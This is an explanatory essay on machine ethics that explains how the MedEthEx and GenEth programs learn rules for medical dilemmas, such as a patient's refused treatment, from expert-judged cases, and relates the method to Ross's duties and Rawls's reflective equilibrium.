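# Learning an ethical principle from expert-judged cases and applying it to new ones

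## What it means to learn an ethical principle from judged cases

Machine ethics is the study of how computers could act, or advise people to act, in ethically acceptable ways. In one method, experts say which action is right in a set of described situations from one narrow domain, such as the treatment of patients. A program then looks for a general principle that agrees with their answers, and that principle is then used to decide situations that no expert has judged.

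The best-documented work on the method is medical, and much of it concerns one problem, the refused-treatment dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who has refused it. The health worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind; forcing the treatment is not an option. The health worker should not challenge the patient's choice needlessly, but may have reason to doubt that the choice is fully the patient's own. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses this dilemma as its test problem.

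Two of the cases call for opposite answers. In one, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because of long-standing religious beliefs against taking medicine. The health worker should accept his refusal. In the other, a man has a very large noncancerous growth on his face that has harmed his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he thinks being an outcast is his lot in life. His doctor believes that depression is behind the refusal, and the doctor should try again to change his mind.

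A judged case is a described choice between actions, together with the action that experts hold to be right. To code a case for the program, an ethicist describes each possible action, estimates how strongly it satisfies or violates each duty at stake, and adds the verdict. The program uses these entries to produce a learned principle, a rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. Later, a health worker with a new patient answers questions about the case, and the program applies the principle to the estimates those answers yield. People interpret the patient's story, and the program works only from the resulting estimates.

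### Ross's duties and the gap he left

The duties in these estimates derive from *What Makes Right Acts Right?* by the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), who thought that the leading moral theories of his time were too simple. Kant had held that some duties, such as keeping promises, have no exceptions. G. E. Moore had held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross used the example of a promise to argue against both. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if doing so could prevent a serious accident, so the duty to keep promises has exceptions. But the promise still counts for something. If keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001, Ross did not think that the extra unit would justify breaking the promise, though a much larger difference would.

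Ross called an obligation of this kind a prima facie duty: a duty that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. He apologised for the Latin, which suggests a mere first appearance, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. His list, which he did not claim to be complete, runs as follows:

- fidelity, the duty to keep promises and not to deceive
- reparation for wrongs one has done
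- gratitude for services one has received
- justice in the distribution of happiness according to merit
- beneficence, the duty to improve the condition of others
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence
- nonmaleficence, the duty not to injure others

Ross held that nonmaleficence is more binding than beneficence, since people do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. He also came to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence, which leaves five basic duties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010).

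When duties conflict, Ross offered little more than the advice to study the situation until one forms the considered opinion that one duty is more pressing than the others. Acting on that opinion is a moral risk. Ross thought the general duties were self-evident, like mathematical axioms, but that no principle leads from them to a verdict on a particular act. That verdict is only a probable opinion, like a judgement about the beauty of a poem. The American philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory without a way to weigh its principles is only "half a conception". Anderson and colleagues add the practical worry that a person can rationalise almost anything by declaring that the duty on his side is the weightiest.

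A single-principle theory avoids this difficulty, and the team first programmed one, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It holds that the right action is the one that yields the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected, so arithmetic settles every conflict. The team moved on because most ethicists think this theory can permit violating a person's rights whenever doing so yields more net pleasure. Ross's theory of several duties seemed closer to expert opinion, and the team intended the learned principle to supply the procedure it lacked for weighing those duties.

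Ross would probably have doubted the repair. He held that no act is right just because it fits a general description, since its rightness depends on its whole nature. For example, a rule might require the health worker to try again whenever depression lies behind a refusal and much is at stake. But the health worker may have promised the patient yesterday not to raise the subject again, and a rule about harm, benefit and autonomy doesn't take promises into account. Ross's account of how people come to know their duties fits the method better. He thought they first see that keeping particular promises is right, and only later grasp the general duty through reflection. He also called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics".

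### Four principles for medicine

Medical ethics has its own, shorter list. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their book *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, keep three of Ross's duties and add one:

- respect for autonomy: letting patients make their own decisions about their care
- beneficence: doing the patient good
- nonmaleficence: not causing the patient harm
- justice: treating people as they deserve and as their rights require

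The added principle, respect for autonomy, reflects a change in medicine from a paternalistic relation between health worker and patient to one in which the patient takes a more active part. According to Anderson and colleagues, a decision is fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient must understand his medical situation and what is likely to follow without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. The man who refuses the antibiotic meets all three conditions, but the man with the growth is not sufficiently free of internal constraints if his doctor is right about the depression.

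The book gives no procedure for resolving conflicts among these four principles, just as Ross gives none for his seven duties. The principles' meaning also shifts a little in use. Ross's nonmaleficence is a duty not to injure people. In the refused-treatment dilemma, a health worker who accepts the patient's refusal of the antibiotic is coded as seriously violating nonmaleficence, although the infection causes the death. This could equally be described as a failure of beneficence. Whoever codes the cases has to settle such questions before any learning begins, and the choice affects which principle is learned.

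### Rawls's procedure of 1951

Long before anyone tried this on a computer, Rawls (1951) described in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* how one might get from verdicts on cases to principles. The article, his first to be published, grew out of his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. In it, he asks whether a reasonable procedure exists for deciding between competing interests, at least in some cases. He compares ethics to inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a theory.

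Rawls first defines whose verdicts should count. A competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, reasons with an open mind, watches for his own biases, and can imagine having the interests of each person involved. Rawls deliberately does not define competence by the conclusions a judge reaches or the principles he holds. He wants agreement among competent judges to be evidence for a principle, which it could not be if they had to accept the principle to qualify as competent.

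Rawls counts only some of these judges' verdicts as considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, and must have looked into the facts and given each side a hearing. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and preferably be an ordinary one. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, Rawls discards all of their verdicts. Finally, the judgement must be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a verdict derived from a principle cannot fairly test that principle.

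The next step is to find principles that account for these judgements. Rawls calls a set of principles an explication if any competent person who applied them consistently would reach the same verdict in each case as the judges reached without them. A single considered judgement can show that an explication is unsatisfactory, because the principles give no answer for that case or give the wrong one. Rawls also wants as few principles as possible, since a separate principle for each case would gain nothing.

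Agreement with past verdicts is only the first of Rawls's four tests. Competent judges must also be willing to accept the principles after open discussion. The principles must resolve disputed and new cases in a way that nearly all of these judges find acceptable. And when a principle clashes with a considered judgement, the judgement should sometimes give way. In Rawls's example, people condemn someone for a character trait that person could not have changed, and many withdraw the condemnation once someone points out the rule it breaks.

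This last test contains the idea Rawls became known for, which he called reflective equilibrium in his 1971 work: adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which matches principles to one's initial judgements with only minor corrections, from a wide one, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and economics. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), reduces the narrow version to four steps: collecting one's moral judgements, filtering them, proposing principles that account for them, and revising the judgements or the principles where they conflict.

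Anderson and colleagues present their method as essentially this one. They find or create dilemmas on which ethicists agree, let the program abstract a principle, test it on further cases and refine it. The two methods are similar, but the program revises only the principle and takes the verdicts as given, so a verdict changes only if an ethicist looks at the principle and changes his mind. In 1951 Rawls excluded judgements on hypothetical cases, so he would not have accepted invented ones. His last condition also rules out verdicts reached by applying a principle already held, and professional ethicists are more likely than most people to reach verdicts that way. Rawls also thought that ethics has no mechanical method of discovery. The program mechanises the search for a rule, but people still choose the duties, code the cases and supply the verdicts.

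### Learning from examples

That search is a form of induction, which starts from cases with known answers and looks for a rule that fits them, whereas deduction applies a known rule to a case. The program needs each case described as a set of features. An ethically relevant feature is an aspect of an action that counts for or against it, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Here each feature takes a whole number from −2, for a serious violation of the corresponding duty, to +2, for the fullest satisfaction of it.

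In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The comparison uses the duty differential, which is how much better one action serves a duty than the other does. Accepting scores 4 lower than trying again on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and 3 higher on autonomy. In the facial growth case, trying again is the right action. It scores the same as accepting on nonmaleficence, 4 higher on beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy.

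The program has to learn when one action is preferable to another. A positive example is a pair of actions in the order the experts endorse, such as accepting over trying again in the antibiotic case. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, which the rule must not cover. A rule is complete if it covers every positive training example, and consistent if it covers no negative one.

The rule "always prefer what the patient wants" gets the antibiotic case right. In the case of the growth, it is incomplete because it does not cover the correct preference, and inconsistent because it covers the wrong one. A more complicated rule is both complete and consistent: prefer an action if it leads by at least 3 on autonomy, or if it leads by at least 4 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy. A list of the two cases with their answers would also be complete and consistent, but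 it would be useless for a third patient. Rawls's objection to a separate principle for each case also applies to such a list.

Generalisation means giving correct answers on cases outside the training set, and completeness and consistency do not guarantee it. Lowering the threshold for beneficence in the successful rule from 4 to 1 produces a looser rule that is still complete and consistent on both cases. Suppose a new patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous, and trying again scores only 2 higher than accepting the refusal on beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy, with nothing at stake on nonmaleficence. Under the looser rule, the health worker should try again, but the original rule gives no answer. Since both rules fit the judged cases, choosing between them requires either a further verdict or a preference built into the program for rules of a certain form.

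### Why researchers chose narrow domains

Each added duty multiplies the combinations a rule must cover, which is one reason Anderson and colleagues worked with four principles instead of Ross's seven duties. The refused-treatment dilemma reduces the task further, to three duties and two possible actions, because justice plays no part in it. Health workers also usually have the facts they need to judge whether a duty is at stake and how strongly. The team believed that biomedical ethicists agree more than specialists in other branches of applied ethics do. This agreement matters because a program can learn a principle only to the extent that the experts agree on the answers.

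Two further reasons were more circumstantial. One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics, and new treatments and an ageing population were creating a demand for advice. For similar reasons, the team began with an adviser and left a machine that acts on its own for later. An adviser can ask its user for the facts, and it can leave the user to decide cases on which the experts don't agree. Rawls had expected this kind of piecemeal progress, with principles that account for "delimited areas" of moral judgement found before a comprehensive set. However, a principle from one area can't be relied on in another. The team supposed that law, business and journalism each have their own set of duties, which would require new cases and new verdicts.

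### Three views and three questions

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what to learn from judged cases. One view is that a few agreed cases yield an explicit rule, which a program can state and apply. The standard example is the Andersons' medical adviser, MedEthEx. Another view is that new decisions should be guided by comparison with the settled cases themselves, as in the old practice of casuistry. Particularists go further and doubt that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. A third view is that a machine should first fit a model to expert verdicts and leave the wording of any principle for later. Meier, Hein and colleagues built a medical ethics adviser on a machine-learning model in *METHAD*. The main points in dispute are whether experts agree enough to supply correct answers, whether a few cases are enough to determine a rule, and how a learned rule works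 in situations that nobody foresaw.

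## The view that a few agreed cases yield an explicit rule

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson made the main case for this view in 2005 and 2006. Once a principle is written down, people can criticise it, check it for contradictions and apply it to further cases of the same kind. Their evidence was MedEthEx, which learned a rule for the refused-treatment dilemma from four judged cases. The rule then gave an answer for each of the 14 other cases possible under their way of describing the dilemma.

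Anderson and colleagues gave three reasons for putting ethics into a form that a computer can use. Increasingly autonomous machines might do harm unless they have some ethical component. Ethical theory would gain from the precision that programming requires. And theories with several duties, such as Ross's, needed a procedure for settling conflicts between those duties.

They judged theories of right action by four standards. A theory should not make the same act both right and wrong, it should give an answer in every dilemma, it should be possible for people to follow, and its answers should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought Ross's theory could fail all four without a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. If one duty favours an act and another forbids it, the theory makes the act both right and wrong, and someone following it can rationalise a choice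 that any expert would condemn.

### Jeremy, the utilitarian program

The team's first program, Jeremy, followed Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, which has no such conflicts. According to the project's website, Machine Ethics, Jeremy dates to a workshop in 2004. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) called Bentham's theory "ideally suited to the task". Bentham himself had described its use as "moral arithmetic".

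The user describes an action to the program Jeremy and names each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converts the pleasure into a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total. Actions that tie for the highest total are equally right.

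Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same information. People tend to estimate the sums, whereas a program can calculate them exactly. A program can also be impartial and go through every possible action.

Anderson and colleagues gave up Jeremy because of the utilitarian theory behind it. Suppose that killing one person would save five others. A user rates death as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable and every outcome as very likely. Killing then scores 1.6 for each of the five survivors and −1.6 for the victim, a total of 6.4. Refraining scores −6.4, so Jeremy recommends the killing. Most people and most ethicists think it is wrong to kill one person to save several. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, tried to show that justice follows from the utilitarian principle, but according to Anderson and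 colleagues, most ethicists remain unconvinced.

A committed utilitarian could reply that the intuition about the killing is mistaken and that the theory should correct it. The team's fourth standard leaves little room for this reply, because it requires a theory to agree with expert intuition. MedEthEx rests on the same assumption.

Jeremy's utilitarian arithmetic includes how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. The team kept these considerations but combined them into the single number that an action receives for each duty.

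### Why the team built an adviser first

The team eventually wanted to build a machine that follows ethical principles in its own behaviour. They began with an adviser partly because it can serve a small group of people in limited circumstances, which makes the task manageable. They also expected the public to accept an adviser more readily, since a person still decides whether to take its advice.

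Susan Leigh Anderson's 2005 symposium paper, *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, explained why disputed cases are harder for an autonomous machine than for an adviser, which can leave the decision to its user. The autonomous machine would either be unable to act or have to choose arbitrarily, and Anderson found both outcomes unsatisfactory.

She then gave a reason she considered better than these practical ones. Anyone who follows an ethical theory has to consider everyone with moral standing, including themselves. If a machine is to guide its own conduct by such a theory, its makers must decide whether the machine has moral standing. Her example is Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", who must obey people even when bullies order him to take himself apart. She argued that it would be wrong to make a robot like Andrew obey such orders. She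 expected the status of real machines to be hard to settle, but a machine that only advises people on how to treat other people avoids the question.

She also explains in her paper why she wanted the machine to have a principle. If designers simply build limits into a machine, the designers are the ones following a principle. She thought machine ethics proper begins when the machine itself has principles, or has a set of judged cases and a procedure for learning principles from them. A sign of this is that the machine can judge a dilemma it has not met before. She also valued consistency. People often abandon their principles when they become emotional, while a machine can follow a principle rigorously and show people what that principle implies. She accepted that a theory may have grey areas or need revision, but she saw any contradiction in it as a reason to rethink the theory or how it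 was programmed.

### What the numbers mean

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) present MedEthEx as a prototype with a training part and an advising part. In training, the program stores each case the ethicist has coded and adjusts its rule. In the advising part, it applies the finished rule.

Both parts use the scale from −2 to +2. The team gave each value a specific meaning for the refused-treatment dilemma:

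| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | The action will probably improve the patient's quality of life greatly | The health worker accepts the refusal and believes it is fully autonomous |
| +1 | The action will probably prevent some harm | The action will probably improve it somewhat | The health worker accepts the refusal but believes it is not fully autonomous |
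| 0 | The action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Not used |
| −1 | The action will probably cause some harm that the health worker could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | The action will probably cause severe harm that the health worker could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved it greatly | Not used |

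Two of the values for autonomy are never used, because the dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy but never involves forcing treatment on anyone. The positive values depend on what the health worker believes about the refusal. If she misjudges the patient, the program cannot detect the mistake.

The two actions get opposite scores on nonmaleficence and beneficence. For example, if trying again would probably prevent severe harm, it scores +2 on nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. The duty differential for each of these duties is therefore 0, 2 or 4 in favour of trying again. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1 and accepting scores +1 or +2, so the differential is 2 or 3 in favour of accepting. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, compared with 729 conceivable combinations of differentials from −4 to 4 on three duties.

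### The four training cases

The team took its verdicts from the intuitions of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had written a book on making decisions for other people, and from its own ethicist, whose views it described as reflecting a general consensus. The four training cases include two that are already familiar, the antibiotic refused on religious grounds and the facial growth.

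The other two cases fall between these extremes. In one, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A medicine could relieve some symptoms, but he refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal is less than fully autonomous because it depends on false information. Still, the medicine would do so little good that the doctor should accept his decision.

In the other case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses more chemotherapy, which would let him live a few months longer with relatively little pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The health worker should try again, because the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and he will lose time he might later wish he had.

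MedEthEx expresses a verdict with the predicate supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. In the antibiotic case, supersedes(Accept, Try Again) is true and supersedes(Try Again, Accept) is false. Swapping the actions to make a negative example reverses the sign of every differential. The numbers in the table stand for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

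| Training case | Right action | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| 2. Virus | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | (0, 2, −2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | (0, −4, 2) |

The chemotherapy case shows how much the coding matters. The ethicist counted the lost months twice, once as harm because the patient would die sooner and once as a lost benefit because he would miss a somewhat longer life. If the ethicist had counted them only as a lost benefit, the positive example would have been (0, 2, −2). That is also the negative example from the virus case, so no rule based on the differentials could have fitted both.

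### How the program arrives at four clauses

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. Anderson and colleagues chose it because they didn't know what relations between the duties to expect. For example, the duties might not form a simple ranking, and some groups of them might behave differently from others. ILP can express many kinds of relation, and a program can check its rules for contradictions.

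A learned principle in this system consists of clauses, and the principle holds if any one of them holds. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials. MedEthEx produced these four, in which Δ stands for Action1's value minus Action2's value:

1. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
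4. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

No differential can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 imposes no condition. Under clause 1, an action is therefore preferable if it leads by at least 3 on autonomy, whatever its differentials on the other two duties.

The program built each clause around one training case and made it as general as possible without covering any negative example. It built clause 2 around the virus case, (0, −2, 2). The clause's minimum for nonmaleficence is −1, one step above the −2 in the negative example (−2, −2, 2), which it must exclude. Its minimum for beneficence is −3 because it must also exclude (0, −4, 2). The two remaining negative examples have −2 and −3 on autonomy, and a minimum of −1 excludes both. Every other minimum above −4 in the four clauses is also one step above a value in some negative example.

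If an action was preferable in a training case, an action that does at least as well on every duty should also be preferable, so a clause can safely cover it. But clause 2 also covers actions that do worse than accepting did in the virus case, because no negative example has ruled them out. The team called this part of the result "somewhat speculative". If a contrary case turns up, the program narrows the clause.

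Other sets of clauses would fit the same examples. The software gave priority to clauses that restrict as few differentials as possible. Whether four cases are enough to determine the rule without such a priority is a separate question.

### The rule in words and in all 18 cases

Anderson and colleagues combine the four clauses into a single sentence. A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence (some harm) or a severe violation of beneficence (a large loss of benefit). Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

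Applying the clauses to every possible case gives the following answers. The numbers in brackets are the clauses that hold.

| Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous refusal | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2) |
| None | Some | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2), virus case |
| None | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (4), growth case |
| Some | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
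| Some | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3), chemotherapy case |
| Some | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (3, 4) |
| Severe | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Great | Accept (1), antibiotic case | Try again (3, 4) |

The rule's answer is to accept the refusal in 11 cases and to try again in 7, and every case gets exactly one answer. Clause 1, which comes from the antibiotic example alone, settles all nine fully autonomous refusals. Clause 4 changes the answer only in the facial growth case, because clause 3 already covers the other cases where clause 4 holds.

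Some of the 18 cases are less realistic than others. In the top row, the treatment would neither prevent harm nor improve the patient's life, so a health worker would have little reason to recommend it.

Suppose a health worker consults the adviser about a new case, in which a patient refuses a tablet out of an irrational fear of tablets. The tablet would prevent some harm but would not improve his quality of life. The health worker doesn't have to know the scale, because the program works out the value for each duty from answers to a series of questions based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma. Each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a value. Trying again to change the patient's mind receives +1, 0 and −1 for the three duties, and accepting his refusal receives −1, 0 and +1.

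The program then tests both orders of the two actions. For trying again over accepting, the differentials are (2, 0, −2), which satisfy clause 3. For accepting over trying again, they are (−2, 0, 2), which satisfy no clause. The program therefore recommends trying again. It can show which clause applied, so a health worker who disagrees can ask whether the clause is wrong or whether she has misjudged the patient.

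### Why fixed weights on the duties fail

Anderson and colleagues rejected a seemingly simpler way to decide such cases, in which an ethicist gives each duty a fixed weight, multiplies each differential by the weight of its duty, and recommends the action with the higher total. They considered it not expressive enough to capture the relations between the duties. They gave no proof, but the four training cases are enough to prove it.

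Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The right action must come out ahead in each case, so the weights have to meet four conditions:

- Antibiotic: −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0
- Virus: −2*b* + 2*a* > 0
- Chemotherapy: 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0
- Facial growth: 4*b* − 2*a* > 0

Doubling the chemotherapy condition gives 4*n* + 4*b* − 4*a* > 0. Adding the antibiotic condition cancels *n* and *b* and leaves −*a* > 0, so the weight on autonomy must be negative. Doubling the virus condition gives −4*b* + 4*a* > 0, and adding the growth condition leaves 2*a* > 0, so the weight on autonomy must be positive. The weight cannot be both negative and positive, so no set of fixed weights gives the right answer in all four cases.

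No system of fixed weights fits both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points of harm and 2 of benefit together outweigh 2 points of autonomy. With fixed weights, 4 points of harm and 4 of benefit must then outweigh 4 points of autonomy, and therefore also 3. In the antibiotic case, those same amounts of harm and benefit are set against 3 points of autonomy, yet autonomy should prevail. The experts treated a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, however much was at stake.

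However, the proof fails if the gap between a partly and a fully autonomous refusal can be larger than one point. For example, if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 4 on nonmaleficence, 2 on beneficence and 3 on autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers in the table. The training cases therefore rule out fixed weights on the team's scale, but not weighing in general. A clause has the advantage that it can make full autonomy decisive without anyone having to find a suitable number for it.

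Some later work in machine ethics has kept the idea of weights. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit start from a philosophical account in which stronger and weaker reasons interact to make an act required, forbidden or permissible. They combine this account with machine learning and argumentation theory, the formal study of how arguments support and defeat one another.

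### What Anderson and colleagues concluded

Under the rule, if a refusal is not fully autonomous, any harm is a reason to try again, but a loss of benefit is a reason only if it is severe. The team took this as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence is more binding than beneficence.

The four verdicts give this conclusion less support than the learned rule suggests, because a rule that treats harm and benefit exactly alike also fits them. This second rule counts "some" as 1 and "severe" or "great" as 2, and the health worker tries again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the scores for harm and benefit add up to at least 2. The growth case scores 0 + 2, the chemotherapy case 1 + 1 and the virus case 0 + 1, which gives the right verdict in all three. The antibiotic case also comes out right because that refusal is fully autonomous. The two rules differ in only one of the 18 cases,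 where there is some harm and no benefit at stake, as with the patient who fears tablets. There, the health worker tries again under the learned rule but accepts the refusal under the second. The support for Ross therefore depends on that one answer, which was not among the training verdicts.

Anderson and colleagues also concluded that they had solved a problem in ethical theory, at least in one constrained domain, by finding a decision procedure for several duties that can conflict. They believed the result also supports Rawls's method, because a plausible principle had emerged from intuitions about particular cases. The title of a later Philosophy Now article for general readers, *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, makes the wider claim that machines can help people work out the principles they should follow.

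Within its domain, the claim to have a decision procedure is sound, because the learned rule settles every conflict that the coding can express. One objection is that the domain is so small that an ethicist could judge all 18 cases in an afternoon and would then need no program to fill the gaps. The method becomes more useful as the number of duties grows. A fourth duty with three levels would bring the number of cases to 54, and a fifth to 162. The team planned to try larger sets of duties and other professions, but MedEthEx shows only that the method works on a very small problem.

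The refused-treatment dilemma also leaves out justice, the remaining principle on Beauchamp and Childress's list. The team wanted to add it next and see how much bioethicists agree on cases that involve it. They knew specialists in other fields disagree about what is just, but hoped bioethicists might agree.

The omission affects some of the cases the adviser is meant to handle. Lack of money is one of the constraints that can make a refusal less than fully autonomous. If a patient turns down a treatment because he can't afford it, and some harm will follow, then under the rule the health worker should try again to change his mind. But he may already want the treatment and need help paying for it. Who should provide that help is a question of justice, which the rule cannot take into account.

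## Learning the relevant features along with the rule

MedEthEx could not take justice into account because the team had fixed three duties and a scale for each before learning began. The team could choose the duties in advance because medical ethics already had Beauchamp and Childress's list of principles. Someone who wants a principle for a car that can take over from its driver has no such list, and may not know whether staying in lane is an ethical matter.

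The Andersons built GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", for domains like this one. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that starts with no features, duties or scales, assuming only that they exist, and obtains them from an ethicist one case at a time. The Andersons acknowledged in *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, that the fixed duties and scales of their previous work had biased the learning towards those duties.

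### From features to a principle

GenEth describes a dilemma with five kinds of entry:

- A feature, such as harm, receives a positive whole number for the degree to which an action has it, or a negative one for the degree to which the action lacks it.
- A duty is an obligation to minimise or maximise one feature. An action that scores +1 on harm scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.
- An action is a list of scores, one for each duty.
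- A case is a list of duty differentials, and its reverse is a negative case.
- A principle is a set of clauses of the same form as in MedEthEx.

The ethicist names the features, and the program infers the duties. If the right action has a feature, or the wrong action lacks it, the program proposes a duty to maximise that feature. In the opposite situation it proposes a duty to minimise it. The ethicist can reject either proposal.

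The program starts with a single clause loose enough to cover every pair of actions, which treats all actions as equally preferable. It then raises the clause's minimums step by step until the clause covers no negative cases. If the clause now misses any positive cases, the program adds a new clause, again as loose as possible, and raises its minimums until it covers at least one of the missed positive cases and no negative ones. The program repeats this until the principle is complete and consistent.

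For example, suppose a dilemma involves a single duty, which an action can satisfy (+1), violate (−1) or leave untouched (0), so the differential between two actions runs from −2 to 2. The only judged case has a differential of 2, and its reverse has −2. A rule that requires a differential of exactly 2 fits both, but it gives no answer for any other differential. GenEth starts with a minimum of −2, which covers both cases, and raises it to −1, which excludes the reverse. The rule now also covers a new pair of actions with a differential of 1. This is correct because the first action does better on the only duty at stake.

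However, the rule also covers a pair with a differential of 0, where neither action is preferable. Once someone enters such a pair as a negative case, the minimum rises to 1. For this reason, Anderson and Anderson call the principle's answers in untested cases provisional.

### How contradictions add features

To show how the list of features grows, Anderson and Anderson use the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system must either notify an overseer or leave the matter alone.

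In the first case, the patient will be harmed if he doesn't take the medicine on time, and the system should notify someone. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature, and the program infers a duty to minimise it. The program then requests a case with the opposite answer. The ethicist describes one in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the system should not notify anyone.

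The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature here. Since the right action lacks it, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. But the right action now does worse than the wrong one on the only duty in the case, and GenEth requires a right action to do better on at least one duty. A finer scale for benefit would not help, so the program prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy, which also matters in the first case.

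In the third case, a medicine would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and the system should notify the overseer. As first coded, this case is identical to that of the slightly more comfortable patient. In both, one level of benefit conflicts with the patient's autonomy, but the verdicts are opposite. An action cannot be right in one of two ethically identical cases and wrong in the other, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist can change one of the verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature. The ethicist chooses to widen the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2 and gives the debilitating symptoms the larger values.

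In the fourth case, the benefit is small again, but the patient does not respond at all. The system should notify the overseer, who needs to know about the silence. This contradicts the second case, and the ethicist resolves it with a new feature, interaction. The final principle for preferring to notify has four clauses, where Δ again stands for the duty differential:

1. Δharm ≥ 1
2. Δinteraction ≥ 1
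3. Δbenefit ≥ 3
4. Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1

Here, "harm" refers to the duty to minimise harm. If we apply the clauses to the two actions in both orders, the system should notify the overseer when this would prevent harm or bring a great benefit, or when the patient is not responding. Otherwise, it should respect the refusal.

Before the silent patient came up, the principle had only three clauses. Anderson and Anderson counted it as a rediscovery of the MedEthEx rule, but it matches only part of that rule. In this example, GenEth's autonomy scale had only one size of difference, so it could not distinguish a fully autonomous refusal from a partly autonomous one. None of the reminder cases corresponds to the antibiotic case, in which full autonomy was decisive.

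The procedure would have been useful in MedEthEx. If the ethicist had counted the cancer patient's lost months only as a lost benefit, GenEth would have reported the contradiction with the virus case and prompted the ethicist for a difference between the two patients. The procedure also comes closer to reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx did, because the ethicist can resolve a contradiction by revising a verdict. The Andersons hoped that the same analysis would help when ethicists disagree, by showing whether they see different features, judge them to be present to different degrees or give them different weights.

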